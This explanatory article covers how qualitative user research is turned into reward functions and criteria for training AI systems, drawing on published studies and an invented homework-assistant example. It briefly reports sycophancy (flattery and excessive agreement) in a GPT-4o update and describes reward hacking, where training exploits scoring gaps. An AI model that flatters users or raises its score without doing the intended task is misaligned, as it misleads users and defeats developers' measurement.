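# Turning user research findings into a reward function for an AI system: processes and open difficulties

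## What user research produces and what a reward function needs

User research is the study of what people do, need and experience with a product, using interviews, focus groups, observation, diaries and surveys. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each output of an AI system. In reinforcement learning, the system produces outputs, the reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A company that builds a chatbot or a tutoring program may have researchers with interpreted accounts of a few users' experiences, but its engineers need a formula that a computer can evaluate without human involvement.

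### What a study delivers

In qualitative studies, which work mainly with words, researchers choose participants more for how much they can tell them than for how representative they are. *Series* (Moser and Korstjens, 2017), a guide for newcomers to qualitative research in primary care, describes samples that are small and deliberately chosen and that may change during the study. It gives "very tentative" estimates of fewer than ten interviews for a study of lived experience, 15 to 20 for a content analysis and 20 to 30 for a study that aims to produce a theory. Researchers stop interviewing at saturation, when new conversations only repeat earlier ones.

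Researchers then code the transcripts by marking passages and giving each one a short label, called a code. In *Development of a Mobile App (iCANSleep) to Treat Insomnia in Cancer Survivors*, a passage could be anything from a phrase to a paragraph. Researchers then group related codes into themes. *A friend during troubled times* studied people who care for relatives with dementia and received professional support through an app. One carer spoke of feeling safe and of how helpful it was to have someone to contact. The researchers coded the passage "Support" and put it under the theme "Filling a gap". The code could describe almost any helpful product, but the theme is a claim about these carers, that something was missing and the app stood in for it.

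Many studies stop short of that second move. *Exploring Participants’ Experiences of Digital Health Interventions With Qualitative Methods* describes a test from the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke: if a researcher could have written a theme before analysing the data ("ease of use", say), it is only a topic summary. *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis* found that such summaries were common in the articles it examined, including those that claimed to use a method that rules them out. Topic summaries can mislead anyone building a reward function because they look like scoring categories, but a label like "ease of use" doesn't help decide which of two answers is better.

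User research produces findings, which are claims about users that hold under certain conditions, and the conditions matter as much as the claims. Korstjens and Moser (2017), in *Series*, the companion article on trustworthiness, leave it to the reader to judge whether a finding carries over to a new setting, since only the reader knows that setting. The researcher must describe the participants and their context in enough detail for the reader to make that judgement. A competent person therefore has to judge whether a qualitative finding applies each time it is used in a new setting, and training has no such person.

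Small samples can also miss rare needs. *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (Squire, Giombi and colleagues, 2024) re-examines five studies of 30 to 70 online interviews each. Ninety per cent of the codes had appeared after 15 to 23 interviews, but new ones kept appearing until almost the last interview, and about half of these late codes came up in only one interview. Squire and colleagues conclude that 90% may be a sufficient target, which is sensible for a written report but less reassuring for a reward function. A need that one interviewee in seventy mentions might be shared by thousands of a product's million users or by hardly any, and researchers can't tell which from a sample they didn't choose at random.

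Interviewing more people improves coverage but produces the same kind of finding. In December 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an AI interviewer talk with 80,508 users in 159 countries, and classifiers built on Claude then sorted the conversations. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 18.8% of respondents most wanted help to excel at work and 8.4% most wanted to learn and grow. After a follow-up question, many who had first mentioned productivity said they wanted time with their families. These percentages count people, so the 8.4% figure can't be used to score a particular reply to a particular learner. Anthropic writes that the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and it describes another study, on wellbeing, as the next step. The respondents were all active Claude users, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their fears.

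### An invented study assistant

An invented example makes the distance easier to see. A researcher interviews twenty pupils about an AI study assistant that helps with homework, and comes back with three findings:

1. Pupils want help that leaves the last step to them, except near a deadline, when they want the whole solution.
2. They dislike long explanations.
3. They lose trust in the assistant after one confident error.

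One of these invented pupils says, "Get me to the line before the answer, then stop." The researcher codes the passage "wants to finish alone" and files it under the theme "the last step is mine". A designer could start work from that, but an engineer who needs a score has trouble with all three findings. The first includes an exception. The second doesn't specify a length. The third is barely about an individual answer, because the error happens in one conversation and the harm appears in later ones, when the pupil checks everything or stops asking.

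### What training needs

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains a plain account of the training loop. The trainers give the language model a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. If x stands for the input and y for the output, the reward function supplies a number r(x, y). Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, writes the quantity that training tries to raise as

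J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, and E is the average over prompts and the model's answers to them. The second term is a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from π_ref, the model at the start of this training. The penalty contains no information about users, so apart from the choice of prompts, the interview findings can enter only through r.

The reward function r also has to score a very large number of outputs. One research run in *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) used 256 prompts per step with five attempts at each, which produced 1,280 outputs per step and 640,000 over 500 steps. One person spending a minute on each output would need more than 10,000 hours to score them all. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) gives about 8,000 outputs per step as typical for a model with 32 billion parameters, so 500 steps would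 require about four million scores.

A researcher can answer "it depends" and then explain on what, but a reward function has to return a single number for every pair of input and output, including pairs that nobody imagined. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that reinforcement learning also assumes this number is fixed for a given situation and action, whereas people's preferences drift. A short reply that gives away the last step and a long one that withholds it go against different wishes of the invented pupils, but r must still score both replies on one scale.

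### How choices become scores

Engineers sometimes write r by hand as a formula. More often, where quality is a matter of judgement, they train a reward model, a second model that predicts the reward people would give. The training data usually consists of comparisons, in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that this is because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is, though developers often reduce it to a plain choice before training.

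The standard bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the twenty invented pupils compare two answers to an algebra question. Answer A stops before the last step, and answer B solves everything. Fifteen pupils choose A, a share of 0.75, and the formula reproduces that share when r_A − r_B = ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit, as do 101.10 and 100, because only the difference matters. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, since the pupils only judged it better than the other answer and both may have been wrong.

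A reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Training lowers the loss −ln P(chosen over rejected), summed over many pairs. With the scores above, each pupil who picks A adds 0.29 to the loss and each pupil who picks B adds 1.39. The total over the twenty choices is lowest when the predicted share of pupils who pick A matches the actual share. The trained model can also score answers that nobody has compared, which makes it usable in a training run with millions of answers, but those scores are extrapolations.

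Suppose the same pupils compare the same answers on the evening before the homework is due, and only six of the twenty choose A. The difference becomes ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85. If the prompt mentions the deadline, a reward model can learn both cases. If the pupils only paste in the question, x is identical on both evenings. Across the two evenings they choose A 21 times out of 40, so the best-fitting difference is 0.10, which is close to indifference even though the pupils had a clear preference each evening. The exception, which was the most useful part of the finding, is lost because x doesn't include the deadline.

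Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". In this case, the formula treats the split of fifteen to five as noise around one shared scale, but five pupils who never want to do the last step themselves would produce the same split and the same score. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) also describe the Bradley-Terry assumption as limiting in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. When a language model supplies the choices, they drop the noise and assume that the higher-scoring option always wins.

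### What somebody has to add

The first gap in the interviews is a lack of definitions. "The last step" is clear enough in algebra but unclear in an essay on the causes of a war, and "near a deadline" could mean an hour or a week. Somebody has to choose the definitions, and they may not match what the pupils meant, which is a question of validity.

The next gap is measurement. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose asking why each objective matters until only fundamental objectives remain, then finding a measurable variable for each. In their driving example, "avoid traffic" leads to "minimize time" and then to trip duration in seconds, which works well. "Drive smoothly" leads to "minimize passenger discomfort" and then to "passenger satisfaction (scalar value)", which seems to rename the problem without solving it. Where no measurable stand-in (a proxy)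 exists, Shi and Knox advise breaking the objective into more concrete parts or redefining it. Redefining it needs care, because the pupils' trust matters just as much when nobody can measure it.

A convenient measurement can also be misleading. Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* describes a team that treated session length as a sign of engagement with its conversational product, and the figures looked strong. Interviews and observation showed that people in the longer sessions were confused and kept rephrasing the same question. The team switched to measuring task completion, and repeat queries fell by nearly a third within two sprints (short development cycles). If session length had been the reward, training would have pushed the system towards confusing people for longer.

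User research findings also lack weights. A pupil will say that long explanations are tiresome and that errors are worse, but not how many extra sentences one avoided error is worth. The choice of weights has large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that, among other changes, added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout.

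Finally, the reward function needs a rule for cases the study didn't cover. None of the twenty invented pupils talked about what the assistant should do when someone writes that they are too upset to work, but the reward function will still score the reply. In a handwritten formula, the score comes from whichever terms apply, perhaps only the one for length. In a reward model, it depends on how the reply resembles those in past comparisons. Unless someone chooses a default, the score in such cases is an accident of how the reward function was built. Training can exploit that accident, which is one route to reward hacking, where the system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

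A capable language model may not produce a good reward function even when given the full research report. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried something close to this with Gemini 3 on three simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. Even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often gave a result no better aligned with it than no description at all. They got better results when one language model played the stakeholder and another a facilitator. The two models worked out a small set of measurable features, and choices between imagined outcomes then set the weights. No human stakeholder took part, and the important quantities in these tasks, such as the number of critically ill people, were already numbers. Homework help has fewer such quantities, so a detailed write-up is unlikely to be enough there either.

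The work runs roughly in this order. A team plans the study so that its findings can be scored, then turns themes from the findings into criteria, which are checkable statements about an output. Next, it chooses a form for the reward, which can be a rubric (a list of criteria with points), a prediction of users' answers to short surveys, or a model learned from dialogue and reactions. Finally, it sets the weights, decides whose findings count where users disagree, and tests the reward before training and again after launch.

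## Planning the study so that its findings can be scored

If a pupil says "near a deadline", the interviewer can ask how near, but an engineer who reads the transcript months later has to guess. A team that intends to train on its findings therefore has to plan for that before the first interview. It has to decide which situations to cover, whom to recruit, whether participants will judge actual outputs or talk in general terms, and whether to ask them for ratings, reasons or both.

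### Which situations to cover

Training raises the average reward over a set of prompts, so unrealistic prompts spoil the result even when the scoring is right. Microsoft Design gives the example of an imagined AI agent that flags issues with sales orders. The early test scenarios assume that each issue affects a single customer order, which keeps the data tidy. Qualitative research then shows that staff usually work across several linked orders, where approvals cascade from one order to the next. Single-order cases are rare, so the tests left out the trade-offs that users face every day. Researchers and data scientists respond by adding multi-order scenarios.

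Better scoring could not have fixed the original tests. Suppose putting an order on hold solves that order's problem but stalls five others. An agent that sees only that order deserves full marks for recommending the hold. The prompt has to include the other five before any reward function can account for them.

For the invented study assistant, the researcher could ask each pupil to describe the last two times they used it, including the hour, the subject and what they typed. Twenty pupils would supply forty episodes. Covering three subjects, with and without a deadline, and with the pupil's own attempt right or wrong, would require 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, with an average of about three episodes each. Some combinations would probably stay empty, so the researcher could check for gaps halfway through and look for episodes to fill them. Diaries would also help, since pupils forget ordinary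 evenings. Microsoft Design recommends diary studies that run alongside development, and quick concept tests with a handful of users in an afternoon.

Reviewing real episodes also shows what information the assistant never receives, such as a deadline that the user leaves out when pasting in a question. If the team learns this early enough, it can have the assistant ask when the work is due.

### Whom to recruit

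If a share p of users has some need and a researcher interviews n users chosen at random, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)^n. If one pupil in twenty has the need, twenty interviews miss it with probability 0.95^20 ≈ 0.36, and getting that below 5% takes 59 interviews. The real chance of missing it is higher, because a pupil can have the need and not mention it.

Saturation gives less protection against missed findings than it seems to, because conversations with similar people about similar situations start repeating sooner. The usual remedy is purposive sampling, or recruiting people because they are likely to differ in some way that matters. For the study assistant, these might be pupils with dyslexia, pupils who share a phone with a sibling, or pupils who tried the assistant and gave up. With purposive sampling, however, proportions in the sample no longer estimate proportions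 among users. Those estimates have to come from another source, such as item-level surveys, in which users answer a short question about one specific output.

If recruitment excludes a group, more interviews won't show what that group thinks. Companies often recruit from their existing users, who are easy to reach and have found the product worth keeping. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI. Of those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Becoming dependent on AI worried 46% of daily users at work and 62% of people who never use it there. Experience may reassure people, or worried people may avoid AI, and the survey can't show which. Either way, a study of users alone would understate how common both worries are.

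Asking users still has some merit. In *AI Use*, a news report on Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users, Kirchner sees a bias in the sample but adds that these respondents at least speak from experience. People who have never opened the study assistant can't say much about how long its explanations should be. Leaving out the pupils who stopped using it is probably more serious, since their reasons for stopping are the failures that a reward function should penalise.

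Some effects of a product are also easier for other people to notice than for its users. In the same interviews, Anthropic found that educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to report having witnessed "cognitive atrophy", a loss of thinking skills through reliance on AI. They had presumably seen it in their students. Pupils may only praise an AI assistant, so researchers studying its effects on them should interview teachers as well.

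### Showing outputs and asking for reasons

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) designed a four-stage study at Google DeepMind to produce a set of rules for a chatbot. The study dealt with harmful or hateful speech about four communities in the United States.

In the first stage, the researchers produced dialogues for participants to judge. Experts on online hate speech listed typical themes for each community. A DeepMind language model then generated hundreds of dialogues for each theme, playing both a hostile user and a chatbot. The researchers chose six to ten of these per session, leaving out anything plainly harmless or very toxic. They wanted ambiguous cases because these would start a discussion and show what participants would and wouldn't accept.

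The second stage consisted of eight 90-minute online focus groups, two for each community, between December 2022 and March 2023. The 44 participants were 12 women, 9 Latino people, 11 African American people and 12 Southeast Asian people. Before the session, each participant rated how appropriate the dialogues were on a seven-point scale and wrote down their reasons. The group then discussed each dialogue, and everyone rated it again without seeing the others' ratings. In each community's first session, the moderator asked what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to choose dialogues for the second session.

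In the third stage, two researchers separately turned the comments into draft rules. For example, one participant's objection that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental towards the user. The two then compared their drafts, kept any rule that only one of them had found, and merged near-duplicates from different groups, which left 38 rules. In the fourth stage, outside experts checked the rules' wording against what participants had said.

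One of the dialogues shows why the reasons mattered. A user from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate at Berkeley and mentions five years of work as a software engineer. The chatbot replies that the user no longer counts as underprivileged. An engineer who saw only a low rating wouldn't know whether the problem was the answer's tone, accuracy or length. Participants explained that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion from too little information and might put someone off higher education. One wanted it to admit that it couldn't judge and to refer the user to somebody who could, which is already close to a criterion for scoring answers.

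Ratings without reasons can also hide harm. In a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic looked for exchanges that might undermine a user's own judgement, for example when the user sends a confrontational message exactly as Claude drafted it. Exchanges with severe potential for this were rare, but users tended to view the potentially disempowering exchanges favourably. A study meant for scoring needs both a rating and the reasons for it on each output, because reasons alone can't be averaged.

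Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with the published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories. The table shows the six categories with the clearest contrast and the share of each rule set's category labels that fell into each one.

| Category | Claude (57 rules) | Sparrow (23) | Llama 2 (11) | STELA (38) |
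|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Rights-respecting | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The developers concentrated on preventing harm, while the participants wanted impartial answers with sources and context, and a chatbot that doesn't assume things about the user. The rules differ even within shared categories. For example, Sparrow's rules on helpfulness mostly call for relevant and concise answers, but the participants' call for additional information on complicated issues.

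Some of this contrast probably comes from how the study was planned. The researchers had removed the most toxic dialogues to protect participants, who therefore had less occasion to propose rules against toxic output. Participants discussed no dialogues about weapons and produced no rules about them. The choice of dialogues also complicates comparisons between the communities, because each one discussed dialogues written about itself. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample and pre-selected dialogues leave gaps in coverage. Ambiguous cases help find a boundary, but a reward function also has to score clear cases, so a study aimed at training should include a few.

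Bergman and colleagues do not report training a model on the 38 rules. They leave open how annotators would interpret the rules, and whether rules from communities reduce harm more than rules from developers. STELA is good evidence that focus groups can produce statements about outputs, but another experiment is needed to test whether people prefer a chatbot trained on those statements.

### Interviews run by a model

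A focus group needs a moderator, which limits how many a team can hold. Anthropic (2025) describes Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that avoids this limit by conducting interviews in writing. In the planning stage, researchers give it their goals, hypotheses and advice on good interviewing. It drafts the questions and conversation flow, and the researchers edit the plan. In the interviewing stage, it talks with each participant for 10 to 15 minutes and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. In the analysis stage, it works with a researcher to answer the original questions from the transcripts and pick out quotations, while a separate AI tool groups recurring themes and counts them.

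The pilot covered 1,250 professionals from crowdworking platforms, of whom 1,000 came from the general workforce, 125 from creative occupations and 125 from science. Nearly all (97%) felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well, which is encouraging about the experience but doesn't establish that their accounts were accurate. Participants described their own use of AI as 65% augmentation, where they work on a task together with the AI, and 35% automation, where the AI does the task. Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations had found 47% augmentation and 49% automation. The two samples differed, and people may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so the gap doesn't prove that participants misreported their use. Still, a team that rewarded collaborative answers because users say they work collaboratively would be relying on the self-reported figure, which is the less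 certain of the two.

For the December 2025 study, Anthropic opened the interview to people with Claude.ai accounts for one week, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether it had taken a step in that direction, and how its development could go against what they valued. Claude-based classifiers assigned each person one main wish and any number of concerns. The most common concern was unreliability, at 26.7%, while 11.7% worried that AI is too restricted and 10.8% that it is too permissive or agreeable. The respondents weren't looking at any replies, so a reward designer can't tell which replies they found too cautious or too compliant.

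STELA's 44 participants spent about two hours each, counting the preparatory survey, for a total of about 88 hours. They rated six to nine dialogues twice, which comes to between 264 and 396 ratings in each round if everyone answered every question. The 80,508 people in the larger study spent 10 to 15 minutes each, for a total of between 13,000 and 20,000 hours, and rated no outputs. The larger study is much better for finding rare needs. A need that affects one user in 10,000 would come up about eight times if affected users took part at the usual rate and all mentioned it. But rating outputs, as STELA's participants did, is much closer to what a reward function has to do, although a few hundred ratings are too few to train a general reward model.

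Open conversation at scale also leaves gaps in the data. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) uses the same interviews to study productivity, but 42% of respondents gave no clear indication on the subject. The interviewer hadn't asked everyone about it directly. Anthropic recommends confirming the results in structured surveys. A study whose findings will be scored should ask every participant the same few questions about the same outputs and leave the rest of the conversation open. Written interviews also miss tone of voice and facial expressions. Anthropic lists this among the pilot's weaknesses, along with the possibility that people answer differently when an AI asks them about AI.

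Anthropic has published less about what happens to the findings afterwards. In its report on the December study, it writes that the interviews reinforced work already under way and raised new questions. It is more definite on *Societal Impacts*, the page of the team that runs such research, where it promises changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. Findings could, for example, inform *Claude’s Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training and which succeeded the rules that Bergman and colleagues examined. However, Anthropic's reports on the two interview studies don't identify any specific change to Claude, or any criterion, reward or weight, that came from an interview. Outsiders therefore can't trace a finding from the transcript to a score.

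### Preferences that form during the interview

People often work out part of a preference while answering, whereas the calculations so far treat preferences as already formed. Without the follow-up question in the December study, many wishes for family time would have been recorded as wishes for productivity. Bergman and colleagues see an advantage in discussion because it can help participants understand their own preferences. Their second round of ratings makes it possible to detect such changes, though their published analysis concentrates on the rules.

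The size of the effect matters for a reward function. When fifteen of the twenty invented pupils chose the answer that stops before the last step, the difference in reward was 1.10. Suppose the researcher keeps the same homework and answers but first leads a conversation about the coming exam, and eighteen pupils now choose the answer that stops. The difference becomes ln(18/2) ≈ 2.20. In theory, training that fully maximises J multiplies the original odds of one answer over the other by e^(difference/β). With β = 1, the first set of choices triples the odds that the assistant stops early, and the second multiplies them by nine.

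It isn't obvious whether to use the choices pupils make before the conversation or after it. The later choices are better considered, and pupils might stand by them later. But a pupil using the assistant at nine in the evening hasn't just had that conversation, and may find an assistant trained on those choices preachy. Group discussion can also push people towards the most confident speaker's view, which is a good reason to collect the second ratings privately, as STELA did. A cautious team would record choices before and after, vary the order and wording of the questions between participants, and rely most on preferences that stay the same across these changes. Where the answers change a lot, the result is a range of rewards rather than a single value, and a single interview isn't enough to estimate how wide that range is.

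Longer contact doesn't remove the problem. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for a month, then interviewed each for two hours. A language model used the chats to predict their answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values. Its predictions matched the participants' own answers only moderately, overweighting self-direction and underweighting tradition. Participants complained that the model read too much into passing remarks. Yun and colleagues also distinguish values (what a person considers important) from preferences (what a person picks over something else). A conversation about hopes mostly yields values rather than the preferences a reward model learns from.

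People's judgements can also change after months of use. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that Claude users' wellbeing tended to be more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude. According to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 people in March 2026 and 624 of them again half a year later. In interviews about skills, 80% said they had improved a skill or gained a new one. Yet among those who returned, the average score for feeling competent fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only statistically significant drop among four wellbeing measures. The drop is small, and the people who returned may not be typical. But a study assistant could produce the same pattern if pupils praise each answer but feel less able by the summer. A team that interviewed them only in the autumn would reward the answers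 they praised.

### Consent to use in training

A consent form should ask separately about using transcripts to write scoring criteria, using them to train a model, and publication. A researcher who reads twenty transcripts and writes the criterion "stops before the last step" can keep the pupils' words in the research files. But a model trained on the transcripts may reproduce personal details, and one pupil's influence is hard to remove from it afterwards. With school pupils, the team would normally need their parents' agreement as well.

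Anthropic's terms show how much a single agreement can cover. Participants in the pilot agreed to research use and to the public release of their transcripts. For the December 2025 sessions, Anthropic lists research, publication and model improvement as uses, and keeps the interviews for up to five years. Staff who review the responses don't see the user's identity. Anthropic handles these interviews under its rules for user feedback. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a privacy policy clause that lets Anthropic use material sent through feedback mechanisms to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training. The clause doesn't mention interviews, so a participant who had opted out could reasonably be unsure whether that choice applied to the interview.

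For sessions from 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also combine answers with aggregated summaries of how participants use Claude, and share answers with outside researchers or journalists, subject to choices that participants make in the session. Linking answers to usage would help with the gap between what people report and what they do, but it asks more of participants than an interview alone. Anthropic's supplementary privacy policy explicitly lists model training among the purposes. Its legal grounds are scientific research, the company's legitimate interests and, "where requested", consent. Another set of terms applies to sessions after 29 September 2026, so a team that wants to reuse old transcripts has to check which terms each participant accepted.

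## Turning themes into defined and measurable criteria

Two people who score the invented study assistant's answers against the theme "the last step is mine" will soon disagree, because nobody has defined a step. To turn the theme into a criterion, a team has to define it, choose a way of applying the definition, and find evidence that the resulting scores reflect what the pupils meant. Social scientists have worked on this kind of problem for over fifty years in measuring concepts such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who evaluates generative AI faces the same problem and should learn from social scientists' methods.

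### Four levels from idea to number

Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, which links the term to things an observer can see.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers, such as guidelines for graders, a classifier or a scoring rule.
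4. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

The main example is text that demeans social groups, which at the background level could mean almost anything offensive about anyone. To systematize it, a team picks particular groups and lists patterns of language, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs, and the sum of the indicators is the extent of demeaning text in an output. The team decides who will count the patterns (sociolinguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers) and writes guidelines for them only after this.

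According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad idea to a measuring instrument without defining the idea. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, relied on crowdworkers who had only a high-level definition, so each worker had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. A reward function built this way would train the model on a mix of the workers' own definitions.

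A written definition also lets more people take part. Pupils and teachers can object to a sentence about what the last step is, which hardly any of them could do if the definition existed only as a classifier.

### The last step at all four levels

At the background level, the invented pupils mean several things by finishing alone. Some like getting the result themselves, some want practice before a test, and some don't want to hand in work that isn't theirs. These meanings would lead to different criteria, because a pupil who wants practice needs a last step hard enough to be practice, while one who wants to feel she finished the problem may be happy with an easy one. Suppose the researcher goes back to the transcripts and finds that most pupils talk about writing down the result themselves. The team settles on that meaning and accepts leaving out the others.

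For the systematized concept, the team restricts itself to maths problems with a single result. It defines the last step as the operation that produces this result, and chooses three indicators, each worth 0 or 1:

- L = 1 if the answer contains correct working up to the line before the result.
- F = 1 if the answer gives the final result.
- D = 1 if the pupil has said that the work is due within twelve hours.

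The score combines them as

s = L × [(1 − D)(1 − F) + D × F]

For the equation 3x + 5 = 20, an answer that stops at 3x = 15 scores 1 without a deadline and 0 with one. These scores are reversed for a full solution. A bare "x = 5" and a refusal to help both score 0 with or without a deadline, because L is 0 for each. If the criterion did not include L, the assistant could meet it on most evenings by writing nothing useful.

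Several of these choices go beyond the interviews. No pupil mentioned twelve hours, and the team also had to decide that D is 0 when nobody has mentioned a deadline. The deadline rule also overrides a minority, since six of the twenty invented pupils still preferred, on the evening before the homework was due, the answer that stops early. The team could accept both kinds of answer near a deadline, but the reward would then not favour giving the full solution to the other fourteen.

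The instrument is a short guide for human graders, with examples and counterexamples for each indicator. Graders see the whole conversation, including anything the pupil wrote about the due date, and mark essays as "not applicable". Before the real scoring starts, two graders try the guide on the same fifty answers.

One of those answers reads: "3x = 15. Now divide both sides by 3." One grader sets F to 0 because x = 5 appears nowhere, so the answer scores 1. The other sets F to 1 because the pupil has nothing left to work out, so the answer scores 0. More training won't resolve the disagreement, because the definition doesn't cover an operation that the assistant names but doesn't perform. The team should show pupils both versions and ask which one leaves the last step to them. If a grader had instead overlooked "x = 5" in a check at the bottom of the page, the definition could stay as it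 is and the guide would need a reminder to read to the end.

Researchers who build AI tutors differ on what counts as giving away the solution. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) asks annotators whether the tutor reveals the final answer, correct or not. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) also includes cases where the tutor makes the remaining work trivial. An answer that stops at 3x = 15 passes under the narrower definition and probably fails under the broader one, yet it is exactly what the invented pupil asked for ("Get me to the line before the answer, then stop"). Macina and colleagues want students to learn the method, which is a different goal from giving pupils the help they say they want. A team has to choose between these goals before it can count how often a tutor gives too much help.

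The measurements are the scores of individual answers and their averages. An average of 0.8 over 500 answers is meaningful only for a specified population, such as maths conversations on school evenings in one term. Wallach and colleagues point out that a team whose system hasn't launched can't simply replay what users typed to another product, because people's messages depend on the replies they have just received. The team can use simulated users instead, but then has to check that they behave like real ones.

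### Definitions written by users

In the invented example, the team wrote the definition and the pupils could only comment on it. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, hand most of that work to users. Their process produces "axes", qualities on which people can rate a model's outputs, and it has four stages:

1. Familiarize: participants learn where the model will be used and how to code text. The practice examples come from an unrelated setting, so that they don't suggest answers.
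2. Interact: participants talk with the model about whatever they like within its intended use. In STELA, by contrast, researchers chose the dialogues.
3. Reflect: participants label passages in their own conversations and in a small shared set, then group the labels.
4. Discuss: the group compares labels, agrees on a set of axes with definitions and examples, and ranks them.

Soni and colleagues piloted the process on a history assistant for high-school students, with 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 working professionals from India. MIT participants' labels for one shared passage about the origins of Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint".

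Both groups used the label "bias", but for different concerns. The Indian group was mostly concerned with religious and colonial bias, and the MIT group with race, slavery and the treatment of Indigenous people. The two sets of labels overlapped ("colonial bias" appears in both), and some of the contrast presumably comes from the topics people chose. MIT participants asked about the American South and the assassination of Malcolm X, while the Indian participants asked about colonial rule and Kashmir. An engineer who only counted labels would have found a shared concern and written one criterion, "the answer is unbiased", which graders could apply in either sense.

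After the discussions, neither group's final list had an axis called "bias", but each had a related axis that a grader can apply much more easily. The MIT group's six axes include "cultural context", which covers how events affected different groups and whether the answer separates minority from majority perspectives. The Indian group's eleven include "inclusive", which calls for key perspectives such as those of coloniser and colonised.

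Some of the axes would still need editing before anyone could score with them. The Indian group's "Fact / Power" combines accuracy, citation and the political alignment of sources, and "Citation" is also a separate axis, so one missing source would lower an answer's score on both. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), which turns Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 scored items, sets a useful standard. Each item should capture a single behaviour, and a higher score should always mean more of it. It therefore has separate items for excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback. By the same logic, the invented pupils' dislike of long explanations would need one criterion for "too long" and another for "too short".

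The CALMA pilot was small, and Soni and colleagues didn't choose participants to represent any community. Men were over-represented in both groups. Six MIT participants met in person, while twelve Indian participants met online, where technical problems left less time for careful definitions. Soni and colleagues suggest using the resulting axes to build training data, but they don't train a model, so it remains unknown whether either group would prefer a model trained on its own axes.

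### Seven kinds of validity

Validity is how well a measurement captures the intended concept. No answer key exists for "the last step is mine", so a team has to collect several kinds of evidence. The table lists the seven kinds that Wallach and colleagues use, with a test of each for this invented criterion.

| Kind of validity | What it means | A practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The definition, instrument and scores look reasonable. | Show a pupil and a teacher the definition and ten scored answers, and ask what looks wrong. |
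| Content | The definition covers the main aspects of the concept, and the instrument matches the definition. | Reread every passage under the theme and list what the definition leaves out. Then compare the graders' guide with the definition line by line. |
| Convergent | Scores resemble those from a trusted instrument for the same or a similar concept. | Score the tutor replies that Maurya and colleagues labelled. Where their annotators found that the tutor revealed the answer, F should usually be 1. |
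| Discriminant | Scores differ from measurements of other concepts. | Compare scores with the length of the answers. If short answers nearly always pass, graders may be rewarding brevity. |
| Hypothesis | Scores confirm something already known about the concept. | Compare replies to "just tell me the answer" with replies to "give me a hint". F should be 1 more often in the first group. |
| Predictive | Scores predict a related event outside the measurement. | Without a deadline, check whether pupils type the result themselves more often after high-scoring answers. |
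| Consequential | The effects of measuring, and of using the scores, are acceptable. | Look for pupils who lose out, and for pupils who invent deadlines to get full solutions. |

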